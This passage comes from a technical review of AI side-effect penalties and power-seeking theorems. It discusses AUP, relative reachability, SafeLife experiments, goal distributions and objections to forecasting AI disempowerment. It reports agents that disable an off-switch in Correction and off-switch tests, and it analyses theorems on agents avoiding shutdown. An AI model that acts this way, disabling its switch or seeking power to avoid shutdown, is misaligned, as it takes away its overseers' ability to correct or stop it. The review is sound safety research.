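The model-free agent fails Correction because it compares outcomes only one step ahead, which misses delayed effects. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now gives an attainable utility of 250. Waiting one step gives 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, though the difference between staying on and being shut down is about 250. The planning agent compares acting once and then doing nothing for several steps with doing nothing throughout. Doing nothing throughout ends in shutdown, so the comparison includes the whole difference.

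Relative reachability fails Correction because it counts only losses, and Offset because it uses the inaction baseline. Its choice of goals explains neither failure. The AUP versions with the same design choices fail the same tests. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and counted both gains and losses. The table is therefore no evidence that random goals work better than one goal per state.

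### Box, Sushi and Vase

Krakovna and colleagues crossed three baselines with three deviation measures: unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. They also varied the discounting and whether the penalty counted only losses or all changes. Sushi and Vase are the two conveyor-belt worlds. In Box, the agent has to push a box out of its way. It can push the box into a corner for good or take a slightly longer route that leaves the box usable.

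In Sushi, relative reachability and attainable utility both failed with the starting-state baseline and did almost perfectly with the inaction and stepwise baselines. In Vase, both passed with the starting-state and stepwise baselines. With the inaction baseline, both put the vase back on the belt whenever the penalty counted all changes. Relative reachability avoided this if it counted only losses and did not discount, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and so incurred no penalty to offset. Both measures passed Box with every baseline, but unreachability failed with all of them because either way of pushing the box gives the maximum penalty.

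Krakovna and colleagues also ran an off-switch test, in which the result under the inaction baseline depended on the summary function. Agents that counted only losses disabled the switch, and those that counted all changes did not, whether their goals were states or reward functions. The two kinds of goal differed visibly only in the Vase environment, where the discounted attainable utility agent that counted only losses sometimes left the vase off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues attributed this to convergence problems in training.

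In these small worlds, it mattered whether the penalty covered many goals or only the goal of returning to the baseline, but the choice of which many goals to cover made almost no difference. The test setup also helped every penalty, because Krakovna and colleagues chose the β that gave each one its best hidden score. A designer who does not know the side effects in advance has no such score to use when tuning β.

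### One random goal in SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of tests with billions of possible states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbors they have. An agent moves through the grid and can create or destroy cells. The three tasks whose names begin with "append" reward the agent for keeping gray cells in marked places, and the fourth, prune-still-easy, rewards it for removing red cells. None of the rewards depend on the green cells, and disturbing them is the side effect. The side-effect score compares the green cells' positions at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent, and each disturbed pattern adds about 4.

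Independent rewards for billions of states would have taken far too long to learn, so the main version used one goal from a learned encoding. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps, and an encoder learned to compress what the agent had seen into a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning the attainable utility for this reward, and the remaining 3.9 million steps learning the task with the penalty. A second version used a random projection. Both versions built on PPO, a standard training algorithm. The comparison groups were ordinary PPO agents with no penalty and agents penalized for any change from the initial state.

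The table compares the results with those of ordinary PPO.

| Task | Encoder goal | Random projection | State-change penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 28% of the side effects, more reward | weaker than the encoder goal on both measures | few side effects, less reward than the encoder goal |
| prune-still-easy | about 75% of the side effects, similar reward | about the same as PPO on both | fewer side effects than the encoder goal, less reward |
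| append-still | 63% of the side effects, less reward | slightly worse than the encoder goal on both | fewer side effects than the encoder goal, less reward |
| append-spawn | 39% of the side effects, 111% of the reward | 52% of the side effects, same reward as the encoder goal | usually no reward at all |

In the first three tasks, little changes unless the agent acts, so a penalty on any state change is close to the side-effect score. In append-spawn, new yellow cells keep appearing at random, and the agent with this penalty wandered about and achieved nothing. The penalty is also the same whether the agent can push a crate back or the crate is stuck in a corner. The paper is inconsistent about how well the projection did in append-spawn. One sentence describes its performance as extremely poor, but the figures in the same paragraph and the later discussion indicate that it did well.

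A run took 8 hours on a graphics processor with the encoder goal and 7.5 with the projection, compared with 6 for ordinary PPO. In append-still-easy, the agent with the encoder goal overtook PPO on reward by step 2.8 million, even though it started on the task only at step 1.1 million. Turner and colleagues think the penalty may have steered the agent towards the task as well as away from side effects. If so, some of the benefit came from something other than keeping options open.

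Turner and colleagues tried 1, 2, 4 and 8 auxiliary goals in append-still-easy, and AUP did poorly with 4 and 8. This surprised them because more goals had reduced side effects in the grid worlds, and they did not explain it. Larger encodings, with up to 64 numbers instead of one, mostly went with more side effects, probably because the agent was worse at learning the attainable utility of these more complicated rewards. But when the agent trained in a new environment every episode, an encoding of 16 numbers showed signs of reducing side effects without lowering reward. A single number may be too little to describe so many environments.

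The sizes of these effects are uncertain. In the main experiment, side effects in append-still-easy were 28% of PPO's, but in later experiments on the same task with the same default settings, they were just over half of PPO's. Results also varied with the set of eight environments each agent trained on. Turner and colleagues scored agents on their training environments, except in the later experiments with new environments.

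SafeLife's version of AUP has no SCALE term and divides only by the number of goals, so the strength of the penalty depends on the units of the encoder's output. If that output were multiplied by ten, the penalty weight λ would have to be divided by ten to get the same behavior. The final weight was 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving. The settings listed in the paper give the projection a weight of 0.001. Since its units also differ from the encoder's, some of the gap between the two may come from the strength of the penalty rather than the goals themselves.

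### Why a few goals can be enough

Turner told AXRP that when he wrote the 2019 paper, he had no formal explanation of why preserving random goals should preserve anything people care about. He noted informally that a dead agent can't achieve any goal and that a faster one can achieve most goals better. He wrote the later paper on power partly to find a formal explanation.

Linear algebra gives a good part of it. Independent random rewards are dense, meaning that every state in the model has some reward, so any change of state affects every goal at least slightly. For a fixed policy, the total discounted reward from each state satisfies V = r + γPV, where r lists the rewards of all states and P holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Solving for V gives

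V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. This inverse amplifies differences between states that last and leaves brief ones almost unchanged. Suppose that under some policy an intact vase has a 1% chance of breaking at each step, and that a wet patch on the floor has a 50% chance of drying. In the language of matrices, "intact" and "wet" are modes of P with eigenvalues μ of 0.99 and 0.5. A reward of 1 for each step that the feature lasts is worth 1 + γμ + (γμ)² + …, or 1/(1 − γμ). With γ = 0.99, this comes to about 50 for the vase and about 2 for the wet patch.

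A random reward function usually contains a little of both patterns. Its values amplify the vase pattern 25 times more than the other, so they differ mainly according to whether the vase is intact. About half of all random goals favor the intact vase and half favor the broken one. AUP takes the absolute value of each change in value, so the two halves add up instead of canceling out.

A small calculation shows how reliable a single goal can be. Suppose a robot jumps to one of 100 positions at random at every step, the vase stays either intact or broken, and each combination of position and vase state has an independent uniform reward between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the values of two positions with the same vase state differ by 1/3 on average, because the robot's next position is random wherever it is now. Breaking the vase changes the value of a given position by about 3.3 on average. In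 more than 90% of random draws of the rewards, this change is larger than the average difference between positions.

Lyle and Rowland (2021) derive the general pattern in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*. If Σ is the covariance of random rewards across states, the covariance of their values is ΨΣΨᵀ, where Ψ = (I − γP)⁻¹. The strongest directions of this matrix are what random goals have in common. Lyle and Rowland also show that these directions are the best features for estimating values under an unknown reward, provided that reward comes from the same kind of independent draw. *Proto-Value Networks* (2023) describes a related result, in which a network with a limited number of features, trained on many auxiliary tasks, learns the strongest directions that the tasks share.

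This explanation is incomplete because P is defined for one fixed policy, whereas attainable utility is calculated with a new policy chosen for each goal. An agent that can change its policy may find something equally good after the vase breaks. In the example with a hundred end states, losing half of them lowered average optimal value by less than 0.01. Turner and colleagues hypothesize that attainable utilities are also strongly correlated across goals, which would explain why one goal was enough in SafeLife.

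### When a sample misses the vase

When the agent collects reward only at the end and there is no discounting, a goal loses attainable utility only if its best end state becomes unreachable. If rewards are independent and uniform and half of the end states become unreachable, each goal has a 50% chance of being affected. The side effect goes undetected if no goal is affected, which happens about 3% of the time with five goals and about once in a billion times with thirty.

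If the loss covers only 1% of the end states, each goal has a 1% chance of being affected, and the probability that 30 draws all miss the loss is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. The same is true of sparse goals, which each reward only one or a few things. If 1% of the tasks on a designer's list concern the vase, a random sample of 30 tasks leaves the vase unprotected 74% of the time, and a sample of five does so 95% of the time. The designer would need 299 draws for a 95% chance of including at least one vase task.

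Small samples also distort the size of the penalty. Suppose each vase task has an attainable utility of 1 that falls to 0 when the vase breaks, and no other task changes. The average loss over the full list is 0.01. A sample of 30 tasks can only give an average loss of 0, 1/30, 2/30 and so on, so the result is either zero or more than three times the correct figure. A designer who knows about the vase can avoid this by including a vase task with a weight of 0.01 and sampling only the other tasks. For unknown side effects, the designer can at least draw several separate samples and compare their penalties for the same action to see how much the result depends on chance.

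These calculations assume exact attainable utilities, so extra draws can only lower the chance of missing a side effect. SafeLife's agents had to estimate these utilities with neural networks and did poorly with 4 and 8 goals, which suggests that adding draws may make results worse when the estimates are rough.

### Tests since 2025

Side-effect penalties based on randomly sampled goals have rarely been tested outside small environments. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a paper on language models that use software tools, notes that research on such agents has mostly examined irreversible actions during evaluation, for example by running risky actions against simulated tools.

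Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) built one such penalty from the learned values of random rewards in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*. Their grid worlds are based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In the simplest world, with no child, 4% of the vats survived without the penalty and more than 99% with it. In a world where the vats formed a C shape, the share that survived rose only from 50% to 67%.

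The penalty was harmful when a person was trapped in a vat on the agent's route. Without it, the agent smashed the vat as a shortcut and freed the person 99% of the time, but with it, the agent left the vat intact and rescued almost nobody. Tong and colleagues added a second term that uses the same random-reward values to estimate how the trapped person is faring. The rescue rate returned to more than 99%, and almost every vat in that world broke. In a world with other vats nearby, the agent smashed the occupied vat but took a detour to avoid smashing an empty one.

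The AUP-inspired method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* runs on language models, but it replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played text adventure games that involve moral choices, while five instances of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each option for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness or trust. The penalty adds up how far each score differs from the score of a safe default action. In one game, the rate of avoidable ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. In another, it fell from 30% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its reward. These results support penalties for known concerns, but they aren't evidence about random goals because people chose the five criteria in advance.

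In a separate coding test, adding overseers did not have the effect that adding goals had in SafeLife. The target rate of harmful code changes was 5%, and the actual rate was 7.1% with one overseer and 4.7% with ten. More overseers make the summed penalty larger, but the method keeps adjusting λ to hold the rate near its target, so it needs no SCALE term.

The same paper compares this adjustment with ordinary AUP at a fixed λ of 0.2. The test is a grid world where eight species are common in summer and scarce in winter, with one auxiliary goal for avoiding harm to each. On a sample run of 70 steps in summer, the fixed penalty led to 88 units of harm and the adjusted one to 61. In winter, the fixed penalty led to 33 units and the adjusted one to 55, but the agent with the adjusted penalty visited almost twice as many cells. The fixed λ is just as strict in winter, when there is little to harm,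 while the adjusted λ is set to target the same rate of violations all year and allows more movement when the risk is low.

Theory gives little further guidance on which goals to sample. The proofs in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* require only that the auxiliary utilities be diverse. The paper's examples, such as preserving the power supply, are goals that a designer would write by hand.

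## How rankings of states depend on the goal distribution

POWER is an average over goals, so it is undefined until someone chooses the distribution D to sample goals from. This choice can change the size of a penalty, and it can also reverse which of two states has more POWER.

### The same states under different distributions

In their paper on optimal policies, Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an environment of eight states. From the starting state, the agent can shut down for good or enter a room on the left or right, and it can't leave a room once inside. Each room has an entrance and two further states. In the right room, the agent can stay in either of these two or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in only one, and if it moves to the other it must move straight back.

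Under independent uniform rewards, POWER is 1/2 in the shutdown state and 2/3 in the right room, and it approaches 7/12 in the left room as γ approaches 1.

Now suppose that D puts all its probability on a single goal, which gives a reward of 1 for each step in the shutdown state and nothing elsewhere. An agent that has shut down has an attainable utility of 1/(1 − γ). Subtracting the present reward and rescaling gives

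POWER(shutdown) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · ( 1/(1 − γ) − 1 ) = 1

No state can score higher when rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent in either room cannot reach the shutdown state, so its POWER is 0. The table compares the shutdown state with one state in each room where the agent can stay, for γ close to 1.

| Goal distribution | Shutdown | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform rewards | 1/2 | 7/12 | 2/3 |
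| Reward only in the shutdown state | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward only in the left-room state | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward only in the right-room state | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward in one of the eight states, each equally likely | 1/8 | 3/16 | 1/4 |

A designer can also mix these goals. If the shutdown goal has probability p and the goals for the two further states in the right room share the remaining probability, POWER is p in the shutdown state and 1 − p in the right room. The shutdown state therefore ranks above the right room only when p is greater than 1/2.

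Even when a goal distribution treats all states alike, the ranking of two states can depend on which distribution is used. Suppose that from one state the agent can settle in any of three end states, and that from another it can settle into any of four loops, each alternating between two states. With independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, POWER is 0.75 for the first state and about 0.71 for the second. If each state instead independently has a reward of 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, POWER is about 0.030 for the first state and 0.039 for the second, because the loops contain eight states in total and so are more likely to include a rare reward than the three end states.

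Turner's thesis proves a similar result for the probability that an action is optimal. In one small environment, going up and going right are equally likely to be optimal when rewards are independent and uniform. If rewards are still independent but high ones are more common, going up can become more likely to be optimal, with a probability of about 0.54 at γ = 0.5. Tarsney's warning about options that nobody can rank by power applies to any notion of power that could help with many different final goals.

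### Counting permuted goals

An agent in the right room still seems to have more power than one that has shut down. Turner and colleagues reach a general claim by comparing each goal distribution with rearranged versions of it.

Permuting the states in any goal distribution D changes which states get which rewards. For example, swapping the shutdown state with a state in the right room turns the goal of being shut down into the goal of being in that state. The orbit of D is the set of all distributions that such permutations can produce from D. Two states can then be compared by counting how many distributions in the orbit give the first strictly more POWER than the second, and how many do the reverse.

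The distribution that rewards only the shutdown state has an orbit of eight distributions, one for each state that could hold the reward. The shutdown state has more POWER than the right-room state under one of them, the right-room state has more under two, and both have zero under the other five.

Turner and colleagues write that s has at least as much POWER as s′ "for most" distributions if, in the orbit of every starting distribution, at least as many members give s more POWER than s′ as give s′ more POWER than s. This is a weaker claim than "most" suggests, because a tie is enough. The left and right rooms tie in the same orbit, for example, because each has more POWER than the other under two members.

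If rewards are independent and follow the same distribution in every state, permuting the states leaves the goal distribution unchanged. The orbit then has only one member, so the count reduces to a single comparison. The order in the first row of the table, with shutdown lowest and the right room highest, therefore holds for any such distribution in which rewards vary, not only the uniform one.

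Turner and colleagues compare states using visit distributions, which list the expected discounted number of visits to each state under a given policy. To compare states s and s′, they collect the visit distributions available from each, ignoring any from s′ that are not the single best choice for any reward function and discount factor γ. If swapping some pairs of states turns the remaining visit distributions from s′ into ones available from s, then s contains a copy of the options of s′. They show that s then has at least as much POWER as s′ for most goal distributions, at every γ. If s also has an option outside the copy that could be the single best choice, then it is false that s′ has at least as much POWER as s for most goal distributions, for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

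The two rooms meet this condition. From the left-room state, the agent can stay there or alternate between two states. From the right-room state, it has the same two options, and it can also move to the second state and stay there. Swapping each left-room state with its counterpart on the right turns the two options on the left into two of the three on the right.

The proof uses the swap to pair each distribution that gives the left-room state more POWER with one that gives the right-room state more. The right-room state has more after the swap because it then has a copy of every option that was valuable on the left. Different distributions remain different after the swap, so at least as many members of the orbit give the right-room state more POWER as give the left-room state more.

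Oberman compares two states only when one state's set of futures contains the other's, and the resulting order holds for every goal. Turner and colleagues require only that one set contain a relabeled copy of the other. Their result covers more pairs of states, but the order can fail for some goals.

Exact copies are hard to find in most environments, since even one extra step on the way to a room can break the symmetry. For γ = 1, Turner and colleagues prove a version of the result that compares only the long-run share of time an agent can spend in each state, so the route does not matter. They also show that policies that maximize average reward tend not to end up in any one given state where the agent could stay forever, which is how shutdown is usually modeled. In the video game Pac-Man, moving towards a nearby ghost leads to one "game over" state, while moving away leaves thousands of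 possible long-run outcomes open. Avoiding the ghost is therefore better for most reward functions, although few of them resemble the game's score.

The distributions under which the shutdown state has less POWER than the left room need not be the ones under which the left room has less than the right, so one cannot simply combine the two counts. An action that leads to a state with more POWER is also not necessarily more likely to be optimal. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, with independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going northeast to one with 2/3. But going northeast is optimal with a probability of 2/3, and going north with a probability of only 1/3. This can happen because POWER depends on how much an agent can gain under each goal, while the probability of being optimal depends only on how often an action is best.

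### What equal counting assumes

Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that counting every member of an orbit equally is itself a weighting, and that people may be more likely to specify some members than others. If a designer is ten times as likely to write the shutdown goal as either of the two right-room goals, the 2 to 1 count above becomes a weighted count of 10 to 2 in favor of shutdown.

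The theorem holds whatever weights a forecaster gives to different orbits, but turning its counts into probabilities requires giving equal weight to every goal within an orbit. Tarsney's conditions for someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals imply equal weights, because they make a goal's probability independent of which outcome gets which utility. A forecaster who knows who built the agent and why has no reason to accept these conditions. Turner and colleagues grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find reward functions in an orbit that do not reward harmful power-seeking.

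A designer who does not want to choose weights could judge policies by the worst case instead of the average, but this gives little guidance. Turner's thesis shows that if the set of possible goals includes a goal and its reverse, every policy falls short of the best achievable result for one of them by at least half the gap between the best and worst.

Being able to correct the agent later can limit the loss. Suppose people can switch the agent to the best policy for the true goal after t steps, and the agent can always return to its starting state within k steps. The loss is then at most 1 − γ^(t+k), which is about 14% for γ = 0.99, t = 10 and k = 5. But if the agent has to make an irreversible choice before it is corrected, the worst-case loss can be total whatever it chooses, even when one choice leaves more options open. Worst-case loss therefore doesn't always reflect the difference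 in options that POWER measures.

### Why AUP can penalize a change that leaves POWER the same

AUP also depends on D when a program samples its auxiliary goals, but gains and losses add up in its penalty, whereas they cancel out in average optimal value. Turner's thesis proves that

E_D | V_R(s) − V_R(s′) | ≥ | V_D(s) − V_D(s′) |

The left side is the expected absolute change in attainable utility, which AUP estimates by sampling goals. The right side is the change in average optimal value. They are equal when attainable utility changes in the same direction for every goal, or not at all. This happens when the system only loses options, because losing an option cannot help with any goal.

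The table gives examples where rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, the agent receives reward only at the end, and there is no discounting. In this setting, the limit of POWER as γ approaches 1 equals average optimal value.

| Change in the end states the agent can reach | Average optimal value | Size of its change | Expected AUP change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four, then two of the same four | 4/5, then 2/3 | 2/15 | 2/15 |
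| Two, then the same two and two more | 2/3, then 4/5 | 2/15 | 2/15 |
| One, then a different one | 1/2, then 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Two, then a different one | 2/3, then 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

In the third row, an action replaces the agent's only possible outcome with another. The agent has no choice before or after, so its average optimal value stays at 1/2. But the two outcomes have independent rewards, and two independent draws between 0 and 1 differ by 1/3 on average. AUP therefore penalizes this swap two and a half times as much as breaking the vase (the first row), although the agent's POWER has not changed.

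The inequality guarantees that a small expected AUP change means a small change in average optimal value for the same D. A large expected AUP change can come from losing options, gaining them or swapping some for others, and the penalty alone does not distinguish these cases. In the Correction grid world, for example, AUP penalizes a gain in POWER.

These guarantees apply to the exact average, and estimating it from a sample of goals adds error. If attainable utility is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a bound in Turner's thesis implies that 185 sampled goals are enough to estimate the expected AUP change to within 0.1 with 95% probability. With 30 goals, the bound gives no guarantee of that accuracy, though the actual error may be smaller.

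Some results hold for any continuous D, meaning a distribution in which no exact reward function has positive probability. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the states' expected AUP difference is below 1. The upper limit for two arbitrary states is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99, so a move that the agent can undo in one step has a small penalty compared with the largest possible one. As γ approaches 1, losing a whole set of long-run options has a higher penalty than losing only part of it, and the choice of D affects the size of the gap but not which penalty is higher.

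### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar prove a counting result that covers only the goals compatible with an agent's training. Their proof uses a theorem by Turner and Tadepalli that does not require decision-makers to be optimal. The theorem depends on whether permuting the agent's rewards, or other parameters of its goal, would change its choice.

Suppose an agent visited some states in training and not others. Changing the rewards of the unvisited states doesn't affect its behavior in training, so a goal remains compatible with training however we permute those rewards. The agent then enters a new situation, where it can either shut down or carry on.

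Suppose shutting down is optimal for one of the compatible goals. Krakovna and Kramar swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to. In their model, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other reward repeatedly, so shutting down is no longer optimal after the swap. Each state the agent can keep returning to allows another swap. If there are nine such states, then in every orbit at least nine times as many compatible goals favor avoiding shutdown as favor accepting it.

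The proof needs some further conditions:

- All rewards are zero or positive. If every state had a reward of −1, carrying on forever at γ = 0.99 would lose about 100, while shutting down would lose only about 1.
- γ is high enough for repeated visits to count for more than one immediate visit. If the agent needs ten steps to reach a state and ten more for each return, γ has to be above about 0.93.
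- The agent can't reach any state from its training once it is in the new situation.

These counts become probabilities only under Krakovna and Kramar's simplifying assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely. Their result improves on counting all possible goals, but it still treats the rewards of all unvisited states as interchangeable, which is reasonable only if training provides no information about those rewards. An agent that has learned to reach coins will also value a coin in a level it has never seen, so a goal that depends on features of the state can carry over from training. *The Veto Variable* makes the related criticism that the result replaces one idealization, an optimal agent, with another, an agent whose goal is compatible with its training.

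### Weighting goals by simplicity

Another alternative to counting goals equally is to give simpler goals more weight. A common formula gives a goal a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. In Pac-Man, a short program can award a point for each dot eaten. If someone shuffled those points at random over every possible screen, computing the new goal would almost always require an enormous table. A few members of an orbit can therefore have nearly all of its weight, leaving very little for the majority.

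The length of a program depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the reference machine that runs it. Changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but K is in the exponent of each weight, so a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about 1,000.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, examine this problem for a related measure, Legg–Hutter intelligence. It scores an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted toward simpler ones. They build an environment in which one first action leads to a reward of 1 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 0 forever. They then choose a weighting that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. A policy that starts with the rewarded action scores above 0.999 and any other policy scores below 0.001, however well either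 would do in other environments.

"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" proves that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure, given a suitable choice of the universal Turing machine that the measure depends on. AIXI, a theoretical agent that is optimal for one machine, can score close to 0 on another where the best possible score is close to 1.

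Leike and Hutter's results concern weights on environments, but simplicity weights on goals have the same weakness. In the two-room environment, suppose the shutdown goal takes 10 bits on one machine and each of the two right-room goals takes 12. If these are the only goals, their weights are in the ratio 4:1:1, and POWER is 0.67 in the shutdown state and 0.33 in the right room. On a machine where the shutdown goal takes 12 bits and each right-room goal takes 10, POWER is 0.11 in the shutdown state and 0.89 in the right room.

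These choices are deliberately awkward, and Leike and Hutter say the machines they use to construct their extreme cases should count as unnatural. But they know of no machine that is clearly natural. One attempt to identify one relied on ranking machines by how briefly each can simulate the others, but no stable ranking of this kind exists. Requiring a machine to have a short translation into some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still choose the standard. A reviewer who uses simplicity weights can at least recalculate the ranking of states with several ordinary programming languages to check whether the order changes, in which case the weights don't settle the ranking.

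### Objections to using the theorems as forecasts

The counting results have drawn the most attention for their use in an argument that advanced AI may disempower humanity. In a 2026 paper, Thorstad raises three objections to this use.

The results concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but the argument requires agents that pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering people. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent with more POWER in the formal sense is only better placed to achieve a range of goals, and it could want that in order to help people. Turner and colleagues caution in their paper that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

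Thorstad's second objection replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave, and every state is something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in either room, so most permuted goals favor going there. With ten states in Dreamland and a single reward to place, ten placements favor Dreamland and two favor the right room. Defenders of the theorem could accept that agents would go to Dreamland, but then Dreamland would be an easy way to neutralize them. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would treat all the Dreamland states as much the same, but then counting states is also a poor guide to how it would treat shutdown. The second reply seems better, and it makes the result depend on which situations count as different states in the model.

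The third objection, the most important for anyone who wants to turn a count into a probability, is that an agent acts on its own rewards, not on other arrangements of them. Thorstad imagines an agent in the two-room environment that has a reward of 3 for shutdown, 2 for each of the two further states on the left, 1 for each of those on the right, and 0 elsewhere. This agent would shut down, even though for γ close to 1, shutdown is strictly the best long-run outcome in only 321 of the 1,680 ways to arrange these eight rewards, or 19%.

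The 19% would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with a different arrangement of its values. Thorstad doubts this for agents that can learn values. He values helping an old lady across the street far above robbing her, and it is not just luck that his preference isn't reversed. Adding more ways to harm her increases the number of arrangements that favor harm, but it hardly makes him more likely to have one of them.

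This objection is a strong one against weighting all goals equally, but it does not provide a better distribution. Thorstad supports his view of learned goals partly with answers from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, it refused. A model's answers in conversation are weak evidence of what it would do as an agent. Krakovna and Kramar's result partly answers the objection, but only to the extent that training does not determine the rewards of new states.

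In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad also criticizes the theorems for assuming almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. A forecast should reflect the choices designers are likely to make, including their mistakes. Thorstad cites work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow suggesting that without such assumptions, only a few general aims are useful for most goals, such as preserving options, keeping one's current goals and leaving less to chance. Thorstad accepts that choosing a good reward function may be hard, but says this needs its own argument.

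Turner later came to oppose using the theorems as forecasts. By 2023 he still thought the mathematics was correct but considered it practically irrelevant to AI alignment. His main reason was that the theorems treat a reward function as the trained system's goal. In training, reward is mostly used to update a neural network, and the resulting policy is neither optimal nor necessarily aimed at reward. *The Veto Variable* also cites this argument, and treats whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as undesirable as an open empirical question.

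Turner's change of mind matters for predicting what an agent will do. A reviewer who uses POWER only to compare how much an agent could achieve from two states does not have to assume that the agent pursues reward, but still needs a defensible D. Turner also allowed that the theorems may describe agents that plan with their own utility function. To apply the theorems to such an agent, a forecaster would need a distribution over the goals it plans with, and those goals may differ from the reward functions its designers could have written.

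## Choosing which features of the world to model

Thorstad's Dreamland objection depends on which situations count as different states. The modeler decides this by choosing which features a state records and how finely, and that choice can affect a measure of power as much as the goal distribution does. The effect is easy to calculate in the vase room, because we can change the features while still drawing each end state's reward independently from the same uniform distribution. As before, the robot collects reward only at the end, without discounting, so its average optimal value is n/(n + 1) when it can reach n end states.

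### Three modeling errors

A designer can omit a feature that matters, add detail that doesn't, or describe one branch of the future more finely than another.

If the model omits the vase, breaking it causes no drop in average optimal value under any goal distribution. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out that when a model merges two situations into one state, a policy that acts on the merged state can't tell them apart. A robot with such a policy could not, for example, take a detour only while the vase is intact.

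Adding a lamp to the room shows the effect of irrelevant detail. The lamp has ten brightness settings, which the robot can change freely before it finishes. Each end state now has ten versions, so the robot can reach 40 with the vase intact and 20 after it breaks. The loss from breaking the vase falls from 0.133 to 0.023, because the best of the remaining 20 is usually almost as good as the best of all 40. Undiscounted relative reachability stays at 0.5, because the robot still loses half of its end states.

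A designer could offset the lower cost by making the penalty weight β about 5.7 times larger, but this fails once the robot can do other kinds of damage. If the robot jams the lamp at one setting, it can reach only 4 of the 40 end states. The cost is 0.176, more than seven times the cost of breaking the vase, and relative reachability is 0.9. If the state recorded only whether the lamp was on or off, jamming the lamp would have the same cost as breaking the vase under each measure. The lamp matters more in the detailed model only because it has more settings.

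Uneven detail has a larger effect. Suppose the state records ten patterns of shards on the floor, and the robot can push the shards into any of them. There are still two end states with an intact vase, but now twenty with a broken one. The robot can reach 22 end states before the vase breaks and 20 afterwards, so the cost is 0.004 and relative reachability is 2/22, or 0.09.

| Features recorded besides the robot's position | End states within reach, before and after | Drop in average optimal value | Relative reachability |
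|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, then 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Vase | 4, then 2 | 0.133 | 0.5 |
| Vase, and a lamp with ten settings | 40, then 20 | 0.023 | 0.5 |
| Vase, with ten patterns of shards | 22, then 20 | 0.004 | 0.09 |

The shards have this effect because the robot can arrange them. If they fall at random and the robot can't move them, average optimal value drops by 0.10, from about 0.77 to 0.67, and relative reachability is 0.17.

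Weights can correct for uneven detail. If each ending with shards has a tenth of the weight of an ending with an intact vase, relative reachability returns to 0.5. For average optimal value, drawing a single reward for all ten shard patterns on the same side of the room brings the penalty back to 0.133. Both corrections require someone to decide that the pattern of shards doesn't matter. Independent uniform rewards look neutral because they seem to avoid such decisions.

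### Sealing the vase away

In all these models, breaking the vase only removes end states, so it can't increase the robot's average optimal value. That guarantee doesn't hold when the robot must choose between two irreversible actions. Suppose it must either seal the vase in a cabinet permanently or break it. If the state records only position and the vase's condition, each choice leaves two end states and an average optimal value of 0.667.

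If the model distinguishes ten patterns of shards, sealing the vase still leaves two end states, but breaking it leaves twenty. The average optimal value is now 0.952 for breaking and 0.667 for sealing, so a robot that tries to keep this value high will break the vase. The orbit theorems also favor breaking it, because the larger set of end states contains copies of the smaller one.

A side-effect penalty can make the same mistake. Before the choice, the robot can reach all 22 end states, so the relative reachability penalty is 0.91 for sealing the vase and 0.09 for breaking it. If the cabinet had a turntable that the robot could turn from outside, and the state recorded its ten positions, the two choices would tie again. A reviewer can look for this error by listing the end states on each side of an irreversible choice and checking whether the extra ones differ in any way that people care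 about.

### Ofer and Turner on who fixes the model

In 2021, Ofer, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argued that POWER depends on arbitrary modeling choices unless the reward distribution is well chosen. Ofer's example is a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, two different sequences of actions can never lead to the same state. The student's possible futures then form a tree that branches in the same way everywhere, and every state has the same POWER under independent rewards.

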